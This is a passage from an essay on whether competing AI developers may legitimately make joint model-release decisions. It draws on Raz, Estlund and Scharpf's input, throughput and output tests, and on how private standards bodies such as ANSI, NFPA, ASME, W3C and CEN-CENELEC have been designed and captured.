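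In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz defends the "service conception" of authority. A body has authority over people if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. The directives should rest on those same reasons, and they replace a person's own judgement on the matter rather than being weighed alongside it. Raz makes an exception for matters in which it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well.

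Suppose a small developer judges correctly whether a model is safe to release in 70 cases out of 100, and the consortium does so in 90. The developer already has a strong reason not to release dangerous models. It will make 10 mistakes if it always follows the consortium, and 30 if it overrules the consortium whenever they disagree. On Raz's account, the consortium has authority over this developer on this subject, and the developer should follow it even when it feels sure of its own judgment.

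The hospital, by contrast, already has strong reasons to protect its patients, so the consortium would have to show that the hospital protects them better without the model. Mosk's comparison of firms inside and outside Project Glasswing suggests the opposite, at least for software companies. The consortium could correctly answer that the hospital also has reason to want the model kept from criminals, but that is a stronger argument for checking customers' identities than for a closed list.

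Raz's test depends on whether people really would do better, so confidence that they would isn't enough. When only the companies hold detailed evidence about their models, outsiders can't tell whether the consortium is right 90 times in 100 or 60. The companies may pass the test without anyone else having grounds to believe it. They may also fail it without noticing, for example if commercial interests have influenced what they count as dangerous.

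Some philosophers think that passing Raz's test is not enough to make a body's authority legitimate. According to the Minnesota Law Review's summary of Raz's article, the most common moderate criticism is that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled. Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community could create this bond. Most of the people an AI consortium affects have not consented to its authority and do not belong to a community with it. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test does not capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. If so, a parliament may be entitled to make a decision about a model even when the developers would have decided better.

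In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which those are, but he denies that it follows that those people should rule. He calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor usually knows far more than the patient, yet the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

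Most people have never consented to their government either, so Estlund needs a test other than consent. He proposes that a justification for power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including mistaken ones, but need not be acceptable to the crazy or the vicious. Under this test, even if the pope knew God's will, Catholics could not use that fact to justify coercing atheists, who can reasonably doubt it. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of his exchange with Caplan, he adds that experts may share some trait that distorts their moral judgment and that researchers have not yet thought to control for. One obvious candidate among AI developers is that they profit from the models they judge.

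Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (2006) that "Because I know best" is, if true, a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. But Estlund does not think that numbers or fairness are enough, since a coin toss is also fair and hardly anyone would feel bound by laws made that way. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong. It does so because the procedure tends to find the truth and people can accept it without first agreeing on who is wisest. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he insists that his question of what makes someone boss is not rhetorical and sometimes has a satisfactory answer.

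A consortium's vote has a weaker claim to authority than a jury's verdict. Jurors hear both sides and gain nothing from the result, whereas the developers produce the evidence, judge it and sell the product. Estlund is more persuasive than Raz about people outside the consortium, because most of what those people would dispute is not technical. The developers are the best judges of whether a model can write a working exploit, but they have no special knowledge of how much danger to a small software firm is acceptable in exchange for greater safety elsewhere. Because only the developers have the evidence, they have a duty to show it to someone whose judgement others can accept. They also have a good claim to advise that person, but not to replace them.

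### Better conduct without authorisation

Companies can improve their decision procedures, but this would not give them the right to decide. Erman and Furendal deny that technology companies are democratic agents, but think they could become "agents of democracy", which strengthen democratic values such as accountability, transparency and inclusion in how they work. The companies' commitments would have to be more than a way to win customers' trust. A consortium that published its criteria, heard objections and gave reasons for its decisions would count as an agent of democracy. It would help create the conditions for later democratic control, but it would still represent only its members.

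Private bodies can become democratic agents when governments delegate authority to them. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor how states apply humanitarian law. Such mandates typically go to civil-society organisations, which have standing because they pursue aims that most people consider morally desirable. Erman and Furendal call this moral authority and contrast it with the market power of technology companies, which they think have bleak prospects of becoming democratic agents. They are less pessimistic about bodies whose influence rests on knowledge. AI developers have influence from both market power and knowledge, so the argument doesn't rule out a mandate for them, but it does give a government reason to consider other bodies first.

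They also object to judging AI governance only by its results, because that takes the goals as given and ignores who chose them. Companies tend to keep control of that choice. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews in which AI practitioners described commercial labs consulting the public quickly and on narrow points, seldom on what problem to solve. A release decision raises the same kind of question that Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024) finds most participation schemes leave out, which is whether AI should be deployed in a given field at all.

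Even inside a single company, a board's formal powers may not be enough to enforce its decisions. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned days later. Landemore and Tasioulas, in *We need to democratize AI*, take no position on whether the dismissal was wise. They think it failed partly because the board lacked legitimacy, meaning the authority to issue binding orders. Four people had made the decision, and their only explanation was a vague statement that Altman had not been candid. The board had not accounted for itself to the employees or to the public.

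A simpler explanation is that the employees and investors whom OpenAI depended on wanted Altman back. The two explanations could both be true. The reversal is good evidence that the board lacked perceived legitimacy among the people whose cooperation it needed, but weaker evidence that it had no right to act, since dismissing the chief executive is ordinary work for a company's board. Similarly, if a consortium tells a member to withhold a valuable model without giving reasons that the member's staff and investors can accept, they may push the company to leave the pact.

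### When a joint decision becomes one for society

No single consideration so far is enough to take a decision out of private hands. Nozick's suitors are affected, a filmgoer's choice costs somebody money, and companies bind each other by contract every day. A workable rule combines three considerations:

**A joint release decision becomes a decision for society when the companies have bound one another to it, people outside cannot reasonably avoid its effects, and those effects could seriously harm their safety, livelihood or basic rights.**

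Someone authorised by the public should then make the decision, approve it, or at least be able to overturn it. This doesn't require a referendum. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), which concerns automated decisions about matters such as jobs, credit and bail, argues that private power needs to be legitimated just as state power does, though not always by the same method. The right method depends on the kind of power and on how burdensome the process would be. A three-week delay may need only an official who can end it, while a permanent list of approved customers needs much more than that.

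The companies have bound one another if any of them would break a promise by acting alone. A shared test binds them in this way if they have agreed to withhold any model that fails it. Outsiders can avoid the effects of a decision to withhold a model if they can get a comparable model, or comparable protection, soon enough for it to help. They can avoid the effects of a release only if they can protect themselves from other people's use of the model, which a small hospital usually cannot do. The rule therefore applies to a lax shared threshold as well as a strict one.

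If four developers agree to postpone a new voice feature by a month, they may violate competition law, but society doesn't need to decide the matter. Project Glasswing had serious effects that were hard to avoid, but Anthropic acted alone and could have added a firm to its list the next day. An agreement to share information leaves every member free to release its models. The four companies that jointly withhold their models from the hospital meet all the conditions. The planned standards body would meet them if its members promised to withhold dangerous models that failed its tests and no outside developer offered anything comparable. Its members would then be doing what *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls governance rather than product design, because they would be setting and enforcing rules about who gets an opportunity.

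Reasonable people will still draw the line elsewhere. A follower of Nozick would never apply the rule to a refusal, however many companies joined it, and would restrict a release only if it violated someone's rights. The most serious challenge comes from someone who applies the all-affected principle fully. They would drop the requirement of an agreement, since the hospital is no better off when a single company with a long lead turns it away. The best answer is that such a lead tends to be short and that a lone company remains free to reverse its decision, but this answer gets weaker the longer the lead lasts. A public authority may also need to stop a single company from publishing the weights of a dangerous model, for reasons unrelated to agreements between companies.

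People will also disagree about what counts as serious harm. Masley makes exceptions for catastrophic risk and concentrated power, which would probably cover a pact on hacking tools but not one on a model that only makes accountants twice as productive. Yet accountants who were denied access under the pact, and were losing clients to those who had it, could reasonably argue that the exceptions should cover threats to their livelihoods too.

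## Three tests of legitimacy: who takes part, how it is done, what results

When competing developers make a decision for society, their right to make it can be judged by three tests. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people affected take part or are represented, throughput legitimacy on how the decision is made, and output legitimacy on whether the results serve the people affected. Scholars devised these tests for governments and have debated them mostly in connection with the European Union, so the tests need some adjustment to apply to a group of companies.

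### Two reasons to obey, and a gap between them

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf introduced the distinction between input and output in 1970 as a point about democratic theory, not about Europe in particular. In *Die Euro-Rettung als Demokratieproblem*, Scharpf (2013) recalls noticing, while teaching his first course on democratic theory at Konstanz, that the classic authors used two different arguments to justify political rule. He named the arguments after the inputs and outputs of a political system.

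In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) asks why anyone has a moral duty to obey a collective decision they dislike. He finds two answers in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. If the people govern, they obey rules they made. If the government works for the people, they obey because it solves problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot. A ban on dumping waste in a river can be justified because the residents voted for it, or because the river is now clean and no factory would have stopped dumping on its own.

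In *Governing in Europe*, Scharpf (1999) later applied the distinction to Europe. He argued that economic and legal integration was weakening national governments' ability to solve problems, and with it their democratic legitimacy, and that European policy did not fully make up for the loss. Voters could still replace their national government, but the new one might be unable to do what they elected it to do. The European Union could solve some problems too big for a single country, but citizens could not vote a European government in or out.

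In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Schmidt pointed out that both tests ignore what happens between the vote and the result. Her throughput test covers whether procedures work, whether officials are accountable and open about what they do, and whether they give outside groups fair access. Other scholars had already used the word, and many had studied its parts, but she combined the parts into a separate test. One of her examples is a European commissioner who gave a large research contract to her own dentist. That was wrong even if the commissioner held her office properly, and would have been wrong even if the research had gone well.

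The European debate is a useful guide because it also concerns a distant, expert body that makes decisions for people in many countries. But the Union's members are states with elected governments, while nobody elected the members of a developer consortium.

### Signs that an outsider can check

In *Vom demokratischen zum legitimen Regieren*, Jörke and Take (2011) proposed judging forms of global governance by how far they meet measurable criteria for input, throughput and output. An assessor can judge release decisions the same way, using the signs below. Most of these can be checked using documents and dates, so the assessor need not judge the companies' motives.

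| Test | Good sign | How to check it | What companies may offer instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Affected groups hold votes that can change the decision | Read the voting rules and see whether the companies can win without any outside vote | Seats on an advisory panel |
| Input | Those groups choose and can replace their own representatives | Ask each group how it made the appointment | A respected figure whom the companies picked |
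| Throughput | The companies fixed the criteria before they knew which models would fail | Compare the date of the threshold with the dates of the test results | General principles with no threshold |
| Throughput | They gave reasons for this particular decision | Look for the evidence, the dissenting views and the options they rejected | A statement that safety comes first |
| Throughput | They answered objections and sometimes changed course | Compare the objections with the replies and with later decisions | A comment form |
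| Output | Harm was lower than it would otherwise have been | Compare similar groups, or compare events with an earlier forecast | The fact that no disaster has happened |
| Output | People did not lose benefits needlessly | Examine refused applications and less restrictive options | Praise from those who got access |

### Votes, and consultation that resembles them

Schmidt counts the regular consultation of interest groups as throughput, though companies can easily present it as input. If the four companies invite a hospital association to comment on who should receive their model, they improve their procedure, but the hospitals still have no share in the decision.

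Even a vote may give outsiders little influence. Suppose the four companies have one vote each, and hospitals, small software firms and patients' groups also have one each. If four of the seven votes are enough, the companies win whenever they agree, but if a decision needs five, they have to persuade at least one outsider.

An outvoted hospital might still object. For Scharpf, consent is the best form of input, because someone who agreed to a decision can hardly complain that it wronged them. Majority rule is harder to justify, because the losing side needs reason to trust that the majority cares about its welfare. Scharpf thinks this trust depends on a shared identity, which citizens of one country may have but a hospital and four AI companies probably do not. The consortium could give the hospitals a veto, but Scharpf warns that seeking agreement can prevent any effective solution. If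 each company may release its model whenever the consortium fails to agree, a veto could block a delay that would have protected everybody.

Votes also have limited authority across national borders. Scharpf wrote of the euro crisis that German voters and their parliament could not authorise German ministers to impose severe sacrifices on the citizens of Portugal. Similarly, a vote for American hospitals would not authorise a consortium to turn away a hospital in Lisbon.

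Those who speak for an affected group may also have lost touch with it. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, cite surveys and interviews by Sandra Kröger, which found that European interest groups, particularly anti-poverty and environmental groups, were somewhat remote from the national members they represent. Adding seats may even make matters worse, since some attempts to improve input can strengthen powerful countries and well-organised industry lobbies, as Steffek (2014) warns in *The democratic output legitimacy of international organizations*. A large hospital chain can afford to send a lawyer to every meeting, but the small firm that wrote one hospital's records system probably cannot.

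### Fixing the criteria before the result

Suppose the companies had seen Mythos Preview beat OpenAI's strongest model by 57.2 to 40.7 on the US government's exploit-writing test, and had then agreed to withhold any model that scored above 50. They would have blocked one competitor's product and cleared the other's. The limit might have been sensible, but outsiders could not have told whether the companies chose it out of concern for safety or commercial rivalry. If they had agreed on 50 a year earlier, neither company could have been sure whose model it would block.

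A consortium can't follow fixed criteria in every case, since a new model may have a dangerous ability that no existing test covers. When that happens, the consortium should say openly that it is departing from its criteria, and add the new danger to the criteria for the next model. An assessor should worry if the exceptions keep favouring the same member.

A body that gives reasons and answers objections is not accountable unless someone can also impose consequences on it. The European Central Bank must explain itself to the European Parliament, but the Parliament cannot sanction it, and Schmidt and Wood call this a thin kind of accountability. A consortium that took questions from hospitals once a year would be no more accountable than the Bank. Schmidt and Wood also say that when elected officials give public reasons, they do so after an election and as a complement to it. A consortium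 that nobody authorised has no earlier authorisation for its reasons to complement, however good they are.

Some secrecy is defensible. The European Stability Mechanism, which lends to euro countries in financial trouble, reveals little because disclosing its actions could alert the markets and hurt the countries it is trying to help. A consortium has a similar reason not to disclose unrepaired software flaws that its members' models have found. This reason doesn't justify concealing the threshold, who voted or how many applicants it refused.

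Rival developers might well catch a consortium member that cheats, but they have much less reason to object to a rule that burdens their customers or companies outside the consortium. The companies may still reply that competitors watch each other closely enough. Schmidt and Wood consider a comparable defence of the European Council, where national leaders meet. On this defence, the Council's members might hold one another to account through deliberation, provided that no member has far more power or voice than the rest.

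### Why results are hard to judge

Steffek (2015), in *The output legitimacy of international organizations and the global public interest*, argues that output legitimacy requires results that serve the public interest, and rejects the common view that equates it with effectiveness. In his account, serving the public interest depends on keeping powerful factions in check, protecting human rights and making well-informed decisions. A consortium could effectively prevent criminals from misusing its models by refusing every small customer, but this might serve the large customers better than the public.

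To pass the output test, a release decision must reduce harm without needlessly withholding benefits. To establish that it meets either condition, an assessor has to compare what happened with what would have happened under a different decision.

Results are hardest to judge when the aim is to prevent a disaster, because a prevented disaster leaves no trace. Suppose releasing a model at once carries a 2% chance of a disastrous attack within six months, and a delay would cut the chance to 1%. Halving the risk is a large benefit if thousands of lives are at stake. But the chance of avoiding a disaster in those six months is 98% with immediate release and 99% with a delay, so an assessor could learn almost nothing from a quiet half-year about whether the delay helped. A disaster during the delay would not prove that the delay was a mistake, either.

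Lost benefits are hard to count too. The companies hold most of the information an outsider would need to estimate either quantity: test results, records of attempted misuse, and applications for access. A consortium that wants to keep its power also has reason to emphasise the attacks it thinks it prevented, while a member that wants to start selling has reason to focus on the lost benefits.

Researchers can recover some of the missing evidence, as Mosk did by comparing firms inside and outside Project Glasswing. The companies could also record how much harm and benefit they expect before each decision, so that others can check the forecast. Once a comparable model becomes available, an assessor could use it to search old copies of the excluded firms' code for flaws, then count how many of those flaws attackers had exploited while the original model was withheld. This would give a rough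 estimate of one harm from withholding the model, but it would not show how many additional attacks an early release would have caused.

Without such evidence, people tend to rely on assumptions. Schmidt finds three questionable ones in defences of the European Union: that results must be good because independent regulators produce them, that they cannot be bad because many parties can veto them, and that the policies inherently serve the general interest. A consortium's defenders might similarly say that its members are experts, that four competitors had to agree, and that its purpose is safety. But agreement among competitors is weak evidence of a good result if they all profit from the same restriction.

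People can also agree on the facts and disagree about the result. Schmidt, following the philosopher Furio Cerutti, argues that good performance is not enough when a policy conflicts with people's values. Two hospitals might accept the same estimates of risk and benefit, yet one would take a small chance of catastrophe in exchange for better everyday protection and the other would refuse.

### Whether strength on one test can offset weakness on another

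According to Schmidt, scholars often treat input and output as able to compensate for each other. Good policy may make up for a lack of participation, and citizens may put up with mediocre results from a policy they chose. She thinks good procedure (throughput) cannot make up for bad results or missing participation, but that corrupt, biased or incompetent procedure can discredit both.

She illustrates this with political scandals. Richard Nixon's attempt to cover up the Watergate burglary cast doubt on his whole record, including his environmental and social policies and the opening to China. The European Commission under Jacques Santer helped prepare the euro and the EU's enlargement, but scandals such as the dentist's contract obscured those achievements.

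These examples are not proof, because a list of famous scandals leaves out cases where the public liked the results and overlooked the bad procedure. Schmidt's claim is also mainly about perceived legitimacy, or what the public will accept. But there is good reason to think that bad procedure also undermines the right to decide. If the companies hid test results, outsiders cannot trust their figures on harm, and any affected groups that voted did so on false information. Good procedure does not strengthen that right to the same degree, because it neither gives the hospital a vote nor protects its patients' records.

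Scharpf's more recent position may appeal to companies with a good safety record, because he now gives output priority over input. He argues that coercive rule is justified only if it serves the common good and treats the governed justly. But he also regards elections as the most important safeguard of output, since voters can remove rulers who fail them. A consortium lacks this safeguard, so its good results last only as long as its members want them to.

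Voters seldom choose the people who run central banks and regulators, but Schmidt argues that national bodies of this kind operate in the "shadow of politics". Elected politicians created them and can change both the bodies and their decisions. A consortium could use this argument to defend having little voter input only if some outside institution had the same power over it.

In *The limits of proceduralism*, Steffek (2019) thinks the concept of throughput has fuzzy borders and lends itself to "apologetic uses" when people apply it as a made-to-measure standard for expert bodies that do not answer to a majority. An unelected body can then choose the one test it can pass. In a passage that Schmidt and Wood quote, Steffek adds that throughput only requires institutions to follow standards of good governance and does not prompt fundamental questions. A consortium could publish its criteria,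 minutes and replies to objections without anyone asking why it was making the decision.

Schmidt and Wood reply that high-quality procedures, or throughput, were always meant to complement good results and adequate participation, not replace them. Their defence is fair, but a company could still use the concept in the way Steffek fears.

Research on social media gives some support to his worry. *Democratic legitimacy in global platform governance* (Haggart and Iglesias Keller, 2021) applied the three tests to four approaches to regulating online platforms. Proposals from outside government tended to concentrate on throughput, and input often received too little attention. Only the British government's approach avoided democratic deficits on all three tests. Four cases cannot establish how private bodies behave in general, but Haggart and Iglesias Keller reasonably conclude that analysts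 should look for rule by and for the people as well as good process. The tests can also be used on a body that a company created. *The Role of Quasi Judicial Oversight* (Chu, 2026) applied them to Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts.

Honest procedure is best treated as a minimum requirement for a joint release decision. If an assessor finds that the companies chose the threshold to suit a member or concealed the evidence, the assessor can reject their claim to legitimacy without applying the other two tests. A consortium that meets the minimum but gives outsiders no say has a better claim than a secretive one, but it still lacks authority over the hospital. Good results do not give it a mandate, though they would be a reason for a government to grant one.

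### What people accept, and what that can show

Survey experiments can help explain why people accept a body's decisions. Researchers typically give randomly chosen groups of respondents different descriptions of the same body and compare how much confidence each group expresses in it. Because the groups are random, a clear difference between them is good evidence that the descriptions caused it.

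Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, ran an experiment of this kind on members of the general population. They tested the effects of procedure and performance, distinguishing democratic, technocratic and fair qualities within each. The organisations included the UN Security Council, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the UN's climate body.

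*Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations* reports that institutional qualities affected confidence in the Security Council and the IMF, and that no single quality was overriding for either body. The climate body was an exception. Public attitudes towards it more likely depend on existing beliefs and cultural conflict, so reforming it would probably do little to improve them.

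A consortium could win acceptance through both fair procedure and good results if people think about AI as they think about finance or security, but even an excellent procedure may change few minds if AI divides people as climate change does. The experiment does not show which is more likely, because governments created all three organisations and none of them sells a product. People may well be harsher on companies that profit from their own decisions. Respondents also reacted only to a description in a survey, which is different from obeying a decision that leaves them worse off.

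Even a perfect experiment would measure only perceived legitimacy. If news of an independent ethics panel raised public support for a consortium from 40% to 55%, the consortium would learn that publicizing the panel increases support, but it would not gain the right to decide which models to release. If the panel had no power, the additional support would rest on a misunderstanding. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* describes perceived legitimacy, which it terms sociological legitimacy, as a poor marker of success. Survey findings are more useful to a body that already has the right to decide and needs people to cooperate with it.

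## The procedures expected of private standards bodies, and how they fail

Governments already let private bodies write rules on which other people's safety depends. Committees of engineers, manufacturers and insurers decide how electrical wiring should withstand a fire and when a boiler should shut itself off, and legislators often adopt these rules with little change. Three leading AI developers are reportedly planning a similar body for AI. They can learn from the procedures that governments expect of such bodies, which set out in detail what throughput legitimacy requires, and from how companies have got round them.

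### Why governments rely on private standards

Governments use private standards partly to save money. A city that adopts a private electrical code does not have to hire its own engineers to test how cables burn. A 1995 US law requires federal agencies to use "voluntary consensus standards", which private bodies write through an open and balanced process, in preference to writing their own. According to *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), the White House Office of Management and Budget's guidance on that law, the policy is expected to save public money, draw on private expertise and encourage trade. An agency may write its own standard if the private one would be unlawful or impractical to use, but it must report its reasons.

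European legislators typically set a general requirement, such as that a toy must not poison a child, and leave the details to standards. The European Commission asks one of three recognised organisations (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) to write a standard. There have been more than 3,600 of these "harmonised standards" over 30 years, according to an opinion published by the European Commission (2023). A manufacturer that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities assume its product meets the legal requirements (EUbusiness). A manufacturer can usually meet the requirements in another way, but then it has to prove it.

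Through trade law, a standards committee can affect the law of a country that sent nobody to its meetings. *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013) describes how the World Trade Organization (WTO) obliges governments to base regulation on international standards, though they have some flexibility about which standard they use and how.

In each of these cases, the private body proposes a rule and a public authority decides what legal effect it will have. A consortium that enforced its own rule on releases would skip the public authority's decision.

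### What a standards body must do, step by step

The most detailed requirements come from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation that accredits the bodies that write American standards. ANSI (2026) told those bodies to confirm by 9 March that they complied with the 2025 edition of its *Essential Requirements*, or they might lose their accreditation. In that edition, ANSI (2025) requires roughly the following steps:

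1. **Openness.** Anyone with a direct and material interest may take part. The body may not set undue financial barriers, make a vote depend on membership of an organisation, or demand unreasonable technical qualifications.
2. **Balance.** The body looks for participants with different interests and prevents any one interest from dominating.
3. **Notice.** The body announces the project publicly, and people have 30 days to comment. If someone claims that the project conflicts with an existing or already announced American standard, the two sides must meet within 90 days of the comment deadline.
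4. **Comment.** The body publishes its draft. If an interested party in a WTO country asks, people must have at least 60 days in total to comment, with exceptions for safety, health and the environment.
5. **Answers to objections.** The body tries to resolve each objection and gives the objector its reasons. If they still disagree, the objection goes to the voting members, who may change their votes.
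6. **Vote.** The body follows a written voting rule. In ANSI's example, most members must cast a vote, and at least two-thirds of those voting for or against must approve.
7. **Appeal.** Anyone harmed by a procedural failing may appeal, first to the standards body and then to ANSI. Any fee must be reasonable, and the body must have a procedure for waiving or reducing it.

If a consortium followed these steps to set a threshold above which its members would withhold a model, the small firm that wrote the hospital's records system could ask for a seat, object to the draft and get a written answer. But it might not be able to appeal on the ground that the threshold was too strict, because ANSI requires an appeals process only for complaints about procedure. A standards body may choose to hear other complaints, and a consortium whose rules decide who can buy a product ought to hear them.

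In Circular A-119, the Office of Management and Budget similarly looks for openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus, which it defines as general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity. It also tells agencies to consider whether fees or meeting formats keep out small businesses and public-interest groups. The circular's definition of a standard excludes institutional codes of ethics, so a company's published principles would not qualify.

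In 2000 the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade agreed on six principles for international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, relevance and effectiveness, coherence, and the development dimension. The development dimension concerns developing countries, which often cannot afford to send experts to every committee. Weiss (2016) stresses that under this decision a standard is international because of the process that produced it, whatever the body calls itself, so three Californian companies could not make their rules international by calling their organisation "global".

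*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) sets weaker participation requirements for standards bodies than ANSI does but gives public authorities more control. The three European standards organisations must "encourage and facilitate" the participation of small firms, consumer groups, and environmental and social groups, but need not give them a vote. When the Commission requests a standard, it decides what the standard must achieve and by when. The Commission and the organisation that drafted the standard then assess whether it meets the request, and the Commission publishes a reference to the standard only if the standard satisfies the law it is meant to support.

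### Twelve more members for six developers

Balance is probably the requirement that AI developers would find hardest to meet. ANSI currently requires that no interest category, individual or organisation dominate the process ("shall"), but it only recommends a balance of interests ("should"). It presents the familiar numerical limits as what "historically" counted as balance, with no interest category having more than a third of the members of a body dealing with safety-related standards, or a majority on any other body.

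Suppose six AI developers, all classed as producers, join a committee that writes safety tests for models. No category may make up more than a third of the committee, so it needs at least twelve other members. For the same reason, those twelve cannot all be customers. They could be six users, such as hospitals and software firms, and six members with other interests, such as insurers and patients' groups.

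If the six developers persuaded everyone that the tests were not safety-related, they would need only six other members on the committee, since six out of twelve is not a majority. An outsider should therefore check how a consortium describes its work before checking who sits on its committee.

Under ANSI's example of a voting rule, twelve votes are enough to approve a standard if all eighteen members vote. The six developers would then need the support of half of the twelve outsiders, and the outsiders could approve a standard that every developer opposed. The outsiders lose this power if too many of them abstain. If nine abstain and the other three vote against a standard, the six developers have two-thirds of the votes that count and can approve it alone. A small software firm may well abstain when faced with a long and highly technical test protocol, so it needs money for expert advice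 as well as a seat.

The developers could not get around the limit by counting sellers of closed models and publishers of open weights as separate interests, because ANSI forbids standards bodies from creating categories to avoid balance. Members must also disclose funding that could affect their classification, so a professor whose laboratory depends on a developer's grants might count as a producer.

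Enforcement is weaker. A committee that falls short of the historical numbers must seek members from the missing groups, unless ANSI has approved another formula. Nobody has to test for dominance until an interested party complains in writing. Large committees are also slow. AARST's *Standards Development Policies and Procedures* (2026), which govern a consortium that writes American radon standards, provide that no category "should" exceed one-third of a committee, but they also limit committee size so that decisions are timely.

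### The packed meeting

In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, a private American body, was considering whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. Almost all conduit at the time was steel. One of the association's professional panels had approved plastic conduit, and a simple majority at the annual meeting could add it to the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law.

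The U.S. Supreme Court described the vote on plastic conduit in *Allied Tube* (1988). Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic. Allied recruited 155 of them, including sales agents and the wife of a sales director. The steel group spent over $100,000 on fees and expenses, and its leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting. The plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390, but would have won by 390 to 164 without the recruits.

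Its manufacturer appealed to the association's board, which replied that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not violated them. A jury later awarded the manufacturer $3.8 million, before trebling, for an unlawful restraint of trade. Allied argued that it deserved the same immunity as someone lobbying a legislature, because so many governments adopted the code. The Court disagreed, because no government had conferred official authority on the association, whatever de facto authority it had, and because some of the people making its decisions stood to profit from them.

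The association's process was open and included a vote and an appeal, but it had no limit on the share of voters who could come from one interest. If that limit had been one-third, the 230 recruits could all have voted only if at least 460 people from other categories had voted too.

The steel companies may have been partly sincere. The jury found that Allied acted in part from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, and there was scientific reason to fear that it would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The 1984 code allowed it in buildings under three storeys, which suggests that a narrower restriction could have dealt with the danger. AI developers who vote to keep a competitor's model off the market may be just as sincere, but that would not show that the restriction had to be so broad.

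### The biased answer

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers writes a boiler code that most US states have adopted. In the early 1970s a small company, Hydrolevel, sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. Unlike the market leader's device, Hydrolevel's had a time delay. Hydrolevel had just won an important customer from the market leader, McDonnell & Miller.

A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the society's subcommittee on heating boilers. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, and they planned a letter to ask the society whether a cut-off with a time delay met the code. The society's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted the reply. The reply, on the society's letterhead, implied that the delay made such a device dangerous. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the reply to persuade customers that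 Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable for damages from an anticompetitive scheme by its volunteers, even though the society had gained nothing from it. The volunteers had acted with the society's apparent authority, meaning that outsiders could reasonably believe they spoke for it.

The steel companies interfered with the making of a rule, whereas in Hydrolevel's case a few insiders controlled how the society applied an existing rule to a competitor's product. A consortium also applies a rule when it decides whether a particular model exceeds an agreed threshold. Even if it sets the threshold through a balanced process, it can still treat a developer unfairly if that developer's competitors interpret the test results.

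Standards bodies often handle conflicts of interest by asking the person with the conflict to step aside. In a consortium of four AI developers, this would leave nobody to judge a model, because every member either made it or competes with the company that did. The consortium would need people from outside the industry to apply the threshold, even if its own engineers had helped to write it.

### The appeal that the objectors lost

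A standards body may follow the rules and still leave the losing side with little protection. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), whose members agree on technical standards for the web, spent several years arguing over Encrypted Media Extensions, which let a browser play copy-protected video. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that was then a member, wanted other members to promise not to sue security researchers and others who bypassed the copy protection for lawful purposes.

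The W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, approved the extensions in July 2017 without such a promise, and the Foundation appealed. Members voted 108 to 57 to uphold the decision, with 20 abstaining. The W3C published the standard in September, and the Foundation resigned.

When W3C members voted on Encrypted Media Extensions, 65% of the votes were in favour, leaving out abstentions. Under the two-thirds rule that ANSI gives as an example, the extensions would have needed 110 votes and failed by two. The W3C had no duty to use that rule, and its members may have been right to approve the standard. But the objectors' chances depended heavily on a threshold the W3C had set itself, and only members could vote, although the standard also affected researchers and viewers who were not members. A consortium of AI developers could likewise have a flawless appeals process and still reject every appeal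 from a hospital if only the developers voted.

### Europe's AI standards

In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards supporting the EU's AI Act by the end of April 2025. The standards mainly concern AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring, so they would not determine whether a company may release a frontier model. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21.

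National standards bodies send delegations of experts to JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, counted 143 members in January 2025 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. If these company and consultancy members were treated as a single interest, they would far exceed ANSI's historical limit for safety standards, though European rules contain no such limit. Grouping them this way is also open to fair objection, because a start-up, a consultancy and a large American developer may often want different things.

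A 2022 amendment to EU law allows only representatives of national standards bodies to accept the European Commission's requests for standards and to adopt the resulting standards. This makes it much harder for companies to win a vote by sending more people. But the amendment gives consumer groups no vote of their own, and companies still supply much of the expertise behind the standards.

After JTC 21 missed its deadline, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up the most delayed standards. Small groups of experts would finish the drafts, and a draft that passed the public enquiry could skip the formal vote that normally follows. They now aimed to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. These measures may have been sensible, but they reduced the chance to object just when companies and governments most wanted a result.

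Similar delays occur outside AI. ECOS (2025), which represents environmental groups in standard-setting, cites an official evaluation that found continuing problems with speed and balanced participation. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, adds that the system has adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, particularly software.

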